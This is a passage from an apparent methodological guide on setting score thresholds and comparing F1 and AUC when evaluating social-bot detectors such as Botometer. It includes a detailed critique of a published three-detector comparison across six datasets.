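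Zhang and colleagues applied the 0.25 threshold to Botometer's complete automation probability (CAP), which assumes that only 15% of accounts are bots. The threshold is less lenient than it looks, because an account with a CAP of 0.25 would have a 0.65 probability of being a bot if half of all accounts were bots. The values 0.25 and 0.76 are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

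The scale can also change between versions of a tool. Botometer's developers rescaled its scores in version 3, and 0.3 on the new scale was about as sensitive as 0.5 on the old one. *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019) took this conversion from a chart in *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019). It applied a threshold of 0.3 to nearly a million accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections and classed 21.1% of them as bots. Anyone who kept using 0.5 after the change would have applied a stricter test, perhaps without knowing it.

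Pew Research Center tested its threshold before using it. Its 2018 study covered 140,545 accounts, and only 636 of them used words that might identify them as bots, so Pew turned to Botometer. On 206 accounts coded by a third party, a threshold near 0.43 gave the most accurate labels. Pew's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* describes a second check, on 100 hand-coded accounts, which produced the result in its title. These tests justify a threshold better than custom does, but they apply to the version of Botometer and the kinds of account that Pew tested. Pew also looked for the highest accuracy, the share of all accounts labeled correctly, and a different threshold may give the highest F1.

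### Thresholds from a false positive limit or from costs

A project that can tolerate only a few wrongly flagged people may prefer to cap the false positive rate. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written posts about disasters, uses limits of 5% and 1%. The researchers use calibration texts to find the threshold that gives the highest true positive rate within each limit, then apply it unchanged to the test data. They also try a "balanced" threshold, which maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

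When two detectors' thresholds are set to give the same false positive rate, the detector that catches more bots has the higher F1. Comparing their F1 scores therefore shows which ROC curve is higher at that rate. The limit on the false positive rate should depend on prevalence, for the reasons given in the discussion of partial AUC.

A strict limit on the false-positive rate also requires many labelled humans. With only 50, one false positive is a rate of 2%, so a 1% limit puts the threshold above every human's score in the sample. With 1,000 humans, the limit allows ten false positives, but the same threshold could easily flag 5 or 15 of the next 1,000.

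An evaluator who can say how harmful each error is can calculate the threshold directly, provided that the scores are calibrated. As in Hand's formula, let c be the cost of missing a bot and 1 − c the cost of flagging a human. Leaving an account with score s alone costs cs on average, and flagging it costs (1 − c)(1 − s). Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

s ≥ 1 − c

If suspending a genuine person is four times as bad as missing a bot, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is the same for every calibrated detector, regardless of its accuracy. Someone who has decided how bad each error is should probably compare the tools by the weighted total of their errors, though, because F1 applies its own weighting.

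### The threshold with the highest F1

For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged accounts plus the number of actual bots. Suppose a collection has 100 bots, and a detector has so far flagged 90 accounts, 60 of them bots. Its F1 is 120/190, or 0.63. Flagging ten more accounts with a score of 0.4 would catch four more bots on average and raise F1 to 128/200, or 0.64. Flagging ten with a score of 0.2 instead would catch only two more and lower F1 to 124/200, or 0.62. Each extra account with score s adds 2s to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so flagging it raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1.

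For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the detector can reach, so it is never above 0.5 and is lower for weaker detectors. If one calibrated detector can reach an F1 of 0.80 and another only 0.50, their best thresholds are 0.40 and 0.25. Using a threshold of 0.5 for both is less fair than it looks, because it is much further from the weaker detector's best threshold.

Katyal's *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports error counts at a threshold of 0.5 for 730 test accounts. F1 recomputed from these counts is 0.92 for the behavioral detector and 0.73 for the content detector. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Each detector's maximum F1 is at least as high as its F1 at 0.5, so the best threshold would be between 0.46 and 0.5 for the behavioral detector and between 0.37 and 0.5 for the content detector.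 The default of 0.5 therefore suits the behavioral detector well but may understate the content detector's F1. The rule applies only loosely to the content detector, because Katyal found that detector overconfident in the middle of the score range.

The threshold also depends on the other accounts in the collection. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. The same item counts as negative if all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, because the maximum F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3. This may be acceptable for summarising a dataset, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to suspend an account.

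The rule also explains why a detector that has learned nothing maximises F1 by flagging every account. Its calibrated score for each account is the prevalence, which is always more than half the F1 of the flag-all baseline. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned subject terms to biomedical articles, using thresholds set to maximise the average F1 over 26,853 terms. The software assigned rare terms such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles.

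Real thresholds differ from half the maximum F1 mainly because real scores are rarely well calibrated. The general version of the theorem still applies to these scores. At the best threshold, the actual share of bots among accounts with that score is half the maximum F1, whether the score is 0.1 or 0.8. A detector calibrated on data with many bots will also give scores that are too high for a collection with few. An evaluator who finds the threshold by trial on a small sample may by chance choose one some distance from the best.

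### Tuning on the test accounts

Some of the reported F1 is due to this luck if the evaluator picks the threshold on the same accounts used for the final test. The ten-account example had its highest F1, 0.86, at a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the same detector then scores ten new accounts. The four bots get 0.85, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six humans get 0.72, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At 0.7, the detector catches one bot and flags one human, so its F1 is only 0.33. At 0.5 it would have been 0.75, so the 0.7 threshold suited the first sample but not this one.

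Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and argue that F1 is especially prone to it when positive cases are rare. They take a classifier with random scores, where the right choice is to flag everyone. The highest-scoring item will sometimes be positive by chance, and flagging only that item may then appear to give a better F1. If 1% of accounts are bots, this can happen in any sample of fewer than about 10,000 accounts. In simulations with a million items per run, the chosen threshold still often flagged only a small fraction of the items when positives were rare.

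Tuning the threshold on the test set also favours detectors that return scores over those that return only labels. If a detector gives every account a different score, the evaluator can try hundreds of thresholds and report the highest F1, which may be high partly by chance. A detector that returns only labels has just one F1 to report.

Tuning the threshold on separate validation accounts doesn't guarantee the best one, but a chance fit to those accounts doesn't inflate the test F1. If the threshold suits only the validation accounts, F1 will be lower on the test accounts.

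### The CSC study

Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, provide the clearest recent evidence on how much thresholds matter. Their detector combines four models, which analyze an account's connections, profile, text and behavior. They apply Platt scaling to each model's scores using validation data, then take a weighted average. A fifth model detects disagreement among the first four. They choose the weights and the threshold together to maximize F1 on the validation accounts, without using the test labels.

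They then tested the same combined scores at two thresholds.

| Dataset | AUC | F1 at the validation threshold | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22 | 0.7801 | 0.5940 (at 0.19) | 0.4362 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.9334 | 0.8827 (at 0.48) | 0.8809 |

On TwiBot-22, changing only the threshold changes CSC's F1 by 0.16. The eight rival detectors in the study's main comparison on that dataset have F1 scores between 0.4765 and 0.5771, so CSC would rank first with its validation threshold and last with the default of 0.5. Its output scores and AUC would be the same in both cases. The default works well on TwiBot-20, so an evaluator who checked only that dataset might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

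Half the maximum F1 is about 0.44 on TwiBot-20 and 0.30 on TwiBot-22, while the chosen thresholds were 0.48 and 0.19. The gap on TwiBot-22 is unsurprising, because an average of calibrated scores is not necessarily calibrated.

A second experiment on TwiBot-22 shows the effect of calibration. The last column gives the calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of bots.

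| How the scores are combined | Best validation threshold | F1 | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, uncalibrated | 0.68 | 0.5887 | 0.7807 | 0.263 |
| Weighted average, uncalibrated | 0.70 | 0.5908 | 0.7808 | 0.264 |
| Simple average, calibrated | 0.18 | 0.5918 | 0.7807 | 0.090 |
| Weighted average, calibrated | 0.20 | 0.5953 | 0.7809 | 0.091 |
| Weighted average with the fifth model, calibrated | 0.21 | 0.5956 | 0.7809 | 0.086 |

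Calibration moves the best threshold for the weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20, but raises AUC by only 0.0001 and F1 by less than 0.005. AUC can change only because Qian and colleagues rescale each model before averaging, which may reorder a few accounts. Calibration makes the scores much easier to interpret, but it adds little to F1 if the calibrated and uncalibrated scores already have their own thresholds. Someone who calibrated the scores and kept the old threshold of 0.70 would probably flag very few accounts.

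Small changes to a model can move its best threshold. In a test of eight versions of the part that examines connections, two had almost identical F1 scores on TwiBot-20, 0.8774 and 0.8773, but their best thresholds were 0.57 and 0.31. A threshold copied from an earlier version of a tool can therefore be badly wrong.

AUC and F1 appear to rank the tools differently on the study's third dataset, MGStBot-large. The competing method there is LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

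| MGStBot-large | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.8532 ± 0.0107 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 |
| LightGBM | 0.8497 ± 0.0093 | 0.9681 ± 0.0015 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three training runs. CSC leads on F1 by 0.0035, about a third of the variation between runs, so the order could easily change with another three runs. LightGBM leads on AUC by 0.0060, four times the larger of the two standard deviations, so that difference looks real, at least on this set of accounts. The reversal may be due to chance, so looking for crossing ROC curves to explain it would be a mistake.

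CSC's lead on TwiBot-22 is clearer, with an F1 of 0.5956 ± 0.0023 against 0.5771 ± 0.0010 for BotRGCN, the best rival. But part of that lead may come from thresholds, because Qian and colleagues state their threshold rule for CSC and its components but not for the rival detectors. The best single component that ignores connections reached 0.5903 with its own validation threshold, which suggests that a simpler rival could come close to CSC if its threshold were set the same way.

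The threshold may not carry over to the whole of TwiBot-22 either. Recalculating from CSC's accuracy of 0.7248 and F1 of 0.5956 shows that at least 20% of the test accounts are bots, compared with 14% in the full dataset. The researchers list the transfer of thresholds between datasets and periods as an open problem.

### Botometer and BotHunter at different thresholds

An older comparison shows that the choice of threshold can change which of two tools ranks higher. In 2024, Akhtar and colleagues compared their own detector, BotSSCL, with several others, and tried Botometer at three thresholds. The Varol column uses the accounts from varol-icwsm.

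| F1 (%) | Varol | Gilani |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer at 0.5 | 75 | 73 |
| Botometer at 0.6 | 75 | 71 |
| Botometer at 0.7 | 73 | 69 |
| BotHunter | 61 | 70 |

On the Gilani accounts, Botometer beats BotHunter at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 but loses at 0.7. On the Varol accounts, it wins at all three. Akhtar and colleagues explain that Botometer flags too few accounts at the higher thresholds. They didn't test thresholds below 0.5, where Botometer might have done even better.

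These appear to be macro F1 scores, which average over both classes. BotHunter's precision on the Varol accounts is 67% and its recall is 61%, which would give an ordinary F1 of 64% rather than the reported 61%. The scores are therefore not comparable with F1 for bots alone, and Lipton's rule does not apply to them. With F1 for bots alone, a different threshold might change the order of the tools on the Gilani accounts.

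There are other reasons for caution. The Gilani test set has only 463 accounts, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the reversal could be due to chance. Botometer had also trained on both datasets, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Botometer across languages and over time

A threshold that works for one group of accounts may fail for another. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested this with accounts that a person could easily classify. The human accounts included those of 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bot accounts included 928 that were mostly in English, many openly labelled as bots, and 27 in German. They added 2,161 of the Varol accounts, then requested scores from Botometer version 3 every day from March 3 to June 2, 2019.

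The AUCs below use each account's average score over the three months. They come from Botometer's language-independent classifier.

| Humans and bots | AUC |
|---|---|
| US politicians and the 928 bots | 0.93 |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | 0.77 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 |
| Varol accounts | 0.86 |
| All accounts | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same bots, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians' scores. Botometer gave German politicians higher scores than American ones, even with a classifier meant to ignore language, so the same threshold would flag a larger share of the Germans as bots.

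Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied the thresholds of 0.76 and 0.25 from earlier studies. The F1 scores are recomputed from their precision and recall.

| Accounts | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score of 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All | CAP of 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | Score of 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
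| German politicians and the 928 bots | CAP of 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

For the German politicians, both thresholds give a lower F1 than the 0.26 that would come from flagging everyone. On all the accounts, the AUC is 0.85, but the F1 at the higher threshold is only 0.30. That threshold is too strict for anyone who wants a high F1, since it misses 80% of the bots. If Keller and Klinger chose 0.76 for scores from before version 3, some of the low recall may come from the change of scale.

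Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found possible automation in one, who had linked a Facebook account so that posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

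The next table gives the percentage of accounts whose label changed because their daily score was above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other.

| Accounts | Score of 0.76 | CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 928 mostly English-language bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Varol bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Varol humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
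| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

These percentages are higher than the share of labels that would change between any two days, because an account counts even if its label changed on only one day in three months. Such changes still make a threshold chosen on one day's scores less reliable on another day. Changing scores could also affect AUC, especially for a researcher who scores each account only once, since Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's AUCs are based on steadier three-month averages.

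Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend testing Botometer on manually labelled accounts from the researcher's own data, with separate samples for different languages and topics, and repeating the test over time. Botometer version 4 came out shortly before their paper, so their exact figures do not apply to it. They expected the problems with language and changing scores to remain.

### The Botometer team's advice

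Botometer's developers have long discouraged users from choosing an arbitrary threshold and treating every account above it as a bot. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues advise users who need labels anyway to check the threshold on their own data. In the guide's case study, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the conclusion, and a reader shown only one of those results could not tell that the finding depended on the threshold.

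Using CAP does not avoid this work, even though CAP is a probability. *Botometer 101* uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged accounts that are human, which is 1 minus precision. A CAP threshold chosen to keep that rate below 10% therefore does not ensure that fewer than 10% of humans are flagged.

In *Social Bots*, Yang and colleagues say the most accurate approach is to label bots and humans from the setting under study and train a new classifier on them. They accept that this is often impractical and suggest an existing tool as the next best option. Labelling a smaller sample just to set the threshold is a reasonable compromise. Beskow and Carley did this for their COVID-19 tweets by labelling 200 accounts by hand, plotting precision against recall, and choosing a threshold to suit their aim of describing the whole conversation. They also compared the scores of all the accounts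 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65.

### A procedure for comparing tools

1. Choose one rule for all the tools before looking at any results. If F1 is the main measure, use the threshold with the highest F1 on separate accounts. If the project can accept only a certain false positive rate, use that limit for every tool. The rule should be the same for all of them, but the resulting thresholds will usually differ.

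2. Set aside labelled accounts for tuning. They should come from the same sources as the test accounts, have the same share of bots, and include no accounts or botnets from the test set. If the share of bots in the collection of interest is different, weight both sets to match it. *CrisisFake* uses weights in a similar way, to give two kinds of human text equal influence on the threshold.

3. For each tool, try every score at which a label changes. This avoids missing the best threshold between the steps of a coarse grid. If no threshold meets the false positive limit, report that, as the *CrisisFake* researchers do, and do not relax the limit for one tool. A tool that returns only labels has to keep its built-in threshold, which the report should mention.

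4. Fix the thresholds and apply them to the test accounts once. Next to each F1, give the threshold, precision and recall, along with the F1 at the tool's default threshold if it has one. A large difference between the two F1 scores warns readers who plan to use the default.

5. Resample the tuning and test accounts many times, choosing the thresholds again each time, and count how often each tool wins. Resampling only the test accounts would leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds.

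6. Plot F1 on the test accounts across all thresholds, with one curve for each tool and a mark at its fixed threshold. Put the share of accounts flagged on the horizontal axis, because a score of 0.5 may mean different things for different tools. If a mark is far below the peak of its curve, the tuning accounts gave that tool a poor threshold. If one curve is above the other almost everywhere, the order by F1 does not depend much on the threshold. If the curves cross near the marks, report the range of thresholds over which each tool leads.

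## Three detectors on six datasets: a comparison worked through

Antenore, Camacho Rodriguez and Panizzi (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Bot Detection Techniques*, compared two small detectors of their own with Botometer version 3 because they wanted a tool for Twitter conversations about Covid-19. The figures below come from their 2021 preprint, which reports AUC, F1, recall, precision and specificity on six test sets. AUC and F1 rank the tools differently on some of the sets, and the other three measures help to explain why.

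### The tools and the test sets

Light, the first of the two small detectors, uses 19 profile features and follows Yang and colleagues' method for BotometerLite. The second, D, uses three features from an account's compressed digital-DNA string. Botometer version 3 uses more than 1,000 features.

Light and D were trained on a few of the eight datasets used to train Botometer version 3. None of those eight is a test set here, so no tool had the advantage of being tested on accounts from its training data. Five of the six test sets come from the Bot Repository. The sixth, Kaiser, consists of the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study.

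Antenore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for Botometer, which they took from Luceri and colleagues' study of the 2018 midterm elections. For Light and D, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1.

The numbers in brackets are each tool's rank on that test set. Bold marks where the F1 rank differs from the AUC rank.

| Test set | Tool | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
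| Botwiki-verified | D | 0.991 (1) | 0.917 (1) | 0.936 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| | Light | 0.990 (2) | 0.916 (2) | 0.857 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| | Botometer | 0.922 (3) | 0.785 (3) | 0.685 | 0.920 | 0.980 |
| Gilani | D | 0.718 (1) | 0.508 (1) | 0.390 | 0.726 | 0.886 |
| | Botometer | 0.689 (2) | 0.456 (2) | 0.341 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| | Light | 0.631 (3) | 0.274 (3) | 0.172 | 0.681 | 0.941 |
| Kaiser | Light | 0.944 (tied 1) | 0.817 (1) | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.951 |
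| | D | 0.944 (tied 1) | 0.683 **(2)** | 0.901 | 0.550 | 0.822 |
| | Botometer | 0.829 (3) | 0.594 (3) | 0.572 | 0.617 | 0.899 |
| Midterm | Light | 0.964 (1) | 0.176 (1) | 0.784 | 0.099 | 0.964 |
| | D | 0.962 (2) | 0.051 **(3)** | 0.875 | 0.027 | 0.859 |
| | Botometer | 0.958 (3) | 0.101 **(2)** | 0.905 | 0.054 | 0.912 |
| Rtbust | D | 0.699 (1) | 0.451 **(2)** | 0.357 | 0.612 | 0.776 |
| | Botometer | 0.625 (2) | 0.473 **(1)** | 0.377 | 0.636 | 0.788 |
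| | Light | 0.613 (3) | 0.217 (3) | 0.131 | 0.636 | 0.928 |
| Stock | D | 0.924 (1) | 0.819 (1) | 0.960 | 0.714 | 0.549 |
| | Botometer | 0.756 (2) | 0.780 (2) | 0.927 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| | Light | 0.631 (3) | 0.375 (3) | 0.285 | 0.548 | 0.732 |

Comparing three tools two at a time on six test sets gives 18 comparisons. AUC and F1 agree on 15 of them. They rank D and Botometer in opposite orders on Midterm and Rtbust, and on Kaiser, Light and D have the same AUC but different F1 scores.

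The datasets differ greatly in size and share of bots. Light needs only an account's profile, but D needs its timeline, so Antenore and colleagues tested D on fewer accounts. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every account as a bot, recomputed from Light's accounts.

| Test set | Light: bots / humans | D: bots / humans | F1 from flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botwiki-verified | 685 / 1,985 | 610 / 1,974 | 0.41 |
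| Gilani | 1,043 / 1,418 | 997 / 1,293 | 0.60 |
| Kaiser | 290 / 1,007 | 232 / 959 | 0.37 |
| Midterm | 37 / 7,416 | 32 / 7,290 | 0.01 |
| Rtbust | 321 / 332 | 314 / 317 | 0.66 |
| Stock | 6,964 / 6,132 | 6,246 / 5,333 | 0.69 |

### Kaiser: the same AUC but different F1 scores

Light and D both have an AUC of 0.944 on Kaiser, but Light's F1 is 0.817 and D's is 0.683. D's threshold is more lenient, so it catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 18% of the humans, whereas Light catches 81% and wrongly flags 5%. The accounts D scored include about four humans for every bot, so nearly half the accounts it flags are human.

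With equal numbers of bots and humans and the same error rates, both tools would have an F1 of 0.87. The difference therefore comes from the tools' thresholds and the share of bots, so it is poor evidence that Light separates the classes better.

The share of bots depends partly on how the researchers put the set together. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues list two Kaiser subsets with no accounts in common, one with 499 humans and 875 bots and the other with 508 humans and 27 bots. Together they have 1,007 humans, the same number as in the preprint, but 902 bots, while the preprint has only 290. Many of the 902 bots came from botwiki, so Antenore and colleagues may have removed those that were already in Botwiki-verified. That would have been sensible, since otherwise the same bots would count in two tests. With all 902 bots and the same error rates, however, Light's F1 would have been 0.87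 and D's 0.86.

Light may also have benefited from Twitter's verified badge, one of the features in Yang and colleagues' model. According to Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, 98% of the humans in one Kaiser subset and 72% in another are verified. By design, Botometer doesn't use the badge, because a detector that relied on it could miss automated accounts that are verified. But the badge can't fully explain Botometer's lower AUC, because D doesn't use profile data and does as well as Light.

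### Rtbust: two badly placed thresholds

On Rtbust, D leads Botometer by 0.074 on AUC but trails it on F1, with a published score of 0.451 against 0.473. Both F1 scores are well below the 0.66 that comes from flagging every account as a bot. Because both tools return scores, each could reach an F1 of at least 0.66 with a low enough threshold. The published F1 scores therefore compare the tools at thresholds that are much too strict for F1.

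Better thresholds might not remove the disagreement entirely. At the published thresholds, Botometer catches slightly more bots than D (37.7% against 35.7%) and wrongly flags slightly fewer humans (21.2% against 22.4%), so its ROC curve is above D's at that point. Since D has the higher AUC, the curves must cross if both tools scored the same accounts. The preprint doesn't show the curves, and an evaluator would need the scores to find out which tool has the higher F1 at its best threshold.

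The F1 difference may well be due to chance, since two percentage points of recall on 314 bots is about six bots. D's lead on AUC looks firmer, at roughly two and a half standard errors if we treat the two tools' errors as independent.

There is a further reason to doubt D's lead, however. Yang and colleagues had earlier measured Botometer's AUC on cresci-rtbust as 0.71, which would put it just ahead of D. They used 693 accounts, and the preprint has 653. Botometer's scores also change over time. On the other three sets that both studies used, Botometer's AUC hardly moved:

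| Botometer's AUC | Yang and colleagues | Antenore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Botwiki-verified | 0.92 | 0.922 |
| Gilani | 0.67 | 0.689 |
| Midterm | 0.96 | 0.958 |
| Rtbust | 0.71 | 0.625 |

Based on the published figures, it is safest to call D and Botometer roughly equal on Rtbust. To settle their order, an evaluator would have to score the same accounts with both tools on saved timelines.

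### Midterm: 37 bots among 7,416 humans

All three tools have an AUC of about 0.96 on Midterm-18, but their F1 scores are between 0.05 and 0.18. The dataset had 42,446 bots when Yang and colleagues counted them, but the version used in the preprint has 37. Twitter had suspended most of the others. This version has 200 humans for every bot, so even Light, which wrongly flags fewer than 4% of the humans, flags about nine humans for each bot it catches.

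The published recall and specificity are enough to recompute F1 for any share of bots, assuming that the error rates stay the same.

| Share of bots | Light | Botometer | D | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5% (as published) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 84% (as in the original dataset) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

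The three tools can now be put in three different orders:

- By AUC: Light, D, Botometer.
- By F1 as published: Light, Botometer, D.
- By F1 with 50% bots: Botometer, D, Light.

The last order is the reverse of the first. Light makes the fewest false positives but misses the most bots, so it does best when bots are rare. Botometer overtakes it once bots make up more than about 23% of the accounts. D never comes first, because at the published thresholds Botometer catches a larger share of the bots and wrongly flags a smaller share of the humans.

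Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found a similar effect from resampling in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. When they raised the share of bots in the sample of German politicians and German bots from 5% to 15%, the AUC stayed at 0.76 but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

None of the three rankings on Midterm is reliable, though. If Light had caught one more of the 37 bots, its F1 with 50% bots would have been 0.88, ahead of D. The AUCs differ by at most 0.006, while the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUC of 0.96 with 37 bots. With 27 German bots, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got a 95% confidence interval for AUC from 0.70 to 0.83.

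The 37 bots are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones Twitter had not removed, so we can learn little from them about how the detectors would do on the tens of thousands it had removed. Midterm's 7,416 humans are still enough to measure false positives. Light has the lowest false positive rate at the published thresholds, at 3.6%, compared with 8.8% for Botometer and 14.1% for D.

### Scores below the flag-all baseline

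All three tools have a lower F1 on Gilani and Rtbust than they would get by calling every account a bot. Light also falls below this baseline on Stock. Most of the tools still have some value on these sets.

On Gilani, 73% of the accounts that D flags are bots, compared with 44% if every account were flagged. D's list would be more useful to a researcher who wanted examples of bots to study, even though it misses 61% of the bots. Flagging every account still gives a higher F1, because recall is perfect and precision is not very low when almost half the accounts are bots.

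The comparison with the baseline shows that the thresholds are wrong for anyone who wants a high F1 on these accounts, and that the differences in F1 between the tools partly reflect how strict each threshold is. On Rtbust, for example, Light and Botometer have almost the same AUC (0.613 and 0.625), but Light's F1 is less than half of Botometer's (0.217 against 0.473). Light flags only 13% of the bots there, while Botometer flags 38%.

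Light does fail on Stock at the chosen threshold. It flags 28.5% of the bots and 26.8% of the humans, barely better than picking accounts at random. Its AUC of 0.631 means that its scores separate bots from humans somewhat better at other thresholds.

D wrongly flags 45% of the humans on the same set, despite its F1 of 0.819. A tool with only this one threshold would have an AUC of 0.75, the average of its recall and specificity. D's actual AUC is 0.924, so it must do much better at other thresholds. Botometer's single-threshold AUC would be 0.70, and its actual AUC is 0.756. D leads on Stock by both measures, but its lead is 0.168 in AUC and only 0.039 in F1 because its threshold is a poor one for this set.

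### Choosing the models on the test sets

The most serious problem with the design is that Antenore and colleagues chose Light and D by their AUCs on the same six test sets. They trained 9,880 models, one for each combination of 247 selections of training data, eight learning algorithms and five sets of features. For each set of features, they ranked the 1,976 candidates by AUC on each test set, added up the six ranks, and kept the candidate with the lowest total for each algorithm. Then they picked one of the remaining eight by hand, looking mainly at the test AUCs and also at cross-validation.

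The AUCs in the final comparison match the ones used for this choice to within 0.001, and the chosen detectors were not tested again on new data. Light and D each scored best among 1,976 candidates, so some of their success is bound to be luck. Botometer was a single finished tool that nobody had adjusted to these accounts.

The published figures don't reveal how much the winners gained. The other digital-DNA models give some reassurance about D. Antenore and colleagues tried four sets of digital-DNA features, and the best model for each had the following AUCs:

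| Features | Rtbust | Gilani | Kaiser | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.943 | 0.922 |
| B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.938 | 0.858 |
| C | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.927 | 0.863 |
| D | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| Botometer, for comparison | 0.625 | 0.689 | 0.829 | 0.756 |

All four models beat Botometer on all four sets, although model C's lead on Gilani is negligible. The leads of 0.10 or more on Stock and about 0.10 on Kaiser are probably too large and too consistent to be due to luck alone. But the researchers chose all four models in the same way, so the smaller leads on Gilani and Rtbust could easily shrink on new accounts.

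They could have avoided the problem by choosing each model on five of the test sets and testing it on the sixth, then repeating this with each set held out in turn. This would have required no new data and no models beyond the 9,880 already trained.

### Different threshold rules

The thresholds were also chosen differently. Botometer's 0.3 came from another study, while those for Light and D were chosen to maximize F1. This gives Light and D an advantage on F1, though a smaller one than it first appears.

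The preprint doesn't state which accounts the researchers used to choose the thresholds that maximize F1. It refers to Yang and colleagues, who found a best threshold of 0.48 in cross-validation and 0.32 on their unseen test sets. The researchers can't have maximized F1 separately on each test set, because then no score would be below the flag-all baseline, and several are. They also can't have chosen Light's threshold on all six sets pooled, because its F1 on the pool would then be at least 0.51, the flag-all baseline there. Recomputed from the published rates, it is 0.42. Light's threshold therefore probably came from its training accounts, and D's may well have too.

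That is good practice, because it keeps the test labels out of the choice of threshold. It also explains why the thresholds fit so badly on Gilani and Rtbust, whose bots get much lower scores than those in the training data. A fair repeat would mean choosing Botometer's threshold on the same training accounts. But Botometer was trained on those accounts, so its scores there would be unrealistically good. A separate labelled sample would be better for all three tools.

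### Three different groups of accounts

Antenore and colleagues considered the differences between the sets of accounts for Light and D too small to mislead. That is reasonable for Rtbust, where D loses only seven of 321 bots, but on Kaiser it loses 58 of 290, a fifth.

Counting the accounts that D cannot score as human lowers its F1 as follows. The last two columns are recomputations and published figures respectively.

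| Test set | D: published F1 | D: F1 with unscored accounts called human | Light: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botwiki-verified | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Kaiser | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Stock | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

D, which had tied with Light on Botwiki-verified, now scores clearly below it. On Stock, D falls to 0.78, the same as Botometer's published F1, though Botometer may also have had missing accounts.

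Botometer seems to have scored yet another group of accounts. Its recall on Midterm is 0.905, which is impossible with 37 bots because catching 33 gives 0.892 and catching 34 gives 0.919. It is also impossible with D's 32 bots. The only total up to 37 that fits is 21, with 19 of them caught. Working back from the precision and specificity gives about 3,800 humans, roughly half the number that Light scored.

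No whole number of correctly classified humans, out of either Light's 332 or D's 317, gives Botometer's specificity of 0.788 on Rtbust. The preprint gives no separate counts for Botometer. Some accounts may have disappeared before the researchers requested its scores, or the requests may have failed. Whatever the reason, the Midterm and Rtbust rows don't compare the tools on identical accounts, and these are the two datasets where D and Botometer swap places. The researchers could have checked whether this matters by recalculating the results on only the accounts that all three tools scored.

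### Which conclusions survive

The abstract of the journal version keeps the preprint's favourable verdict, reporting that all the new approaches produced "excellent results" compared with Botometer version 3 and that digital-DNA methods work well on bots that act together.

The second claim is the best supported. On cresci-stock, whose bots had similar timelines, D's AUC is 0.17 higher than Botometer's and 0.29 higher than Light's, and all four digital-DNA models did well. However, this is only one collection of coordinated bots, and researchers identified them by their similar timelines, which gives an advantage to any method that uses timelines.

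The claim of excellent results is fair for D on Botwiki-verified, Kaiser and Stock. On Gilani its lead over Botometer is small, and on Midterm and Rtbust no detector reliably wins. It is still impressive that a detector with three features matches one with over 1,000, although D needs a timeline for every account and so does little to reduce the data required.

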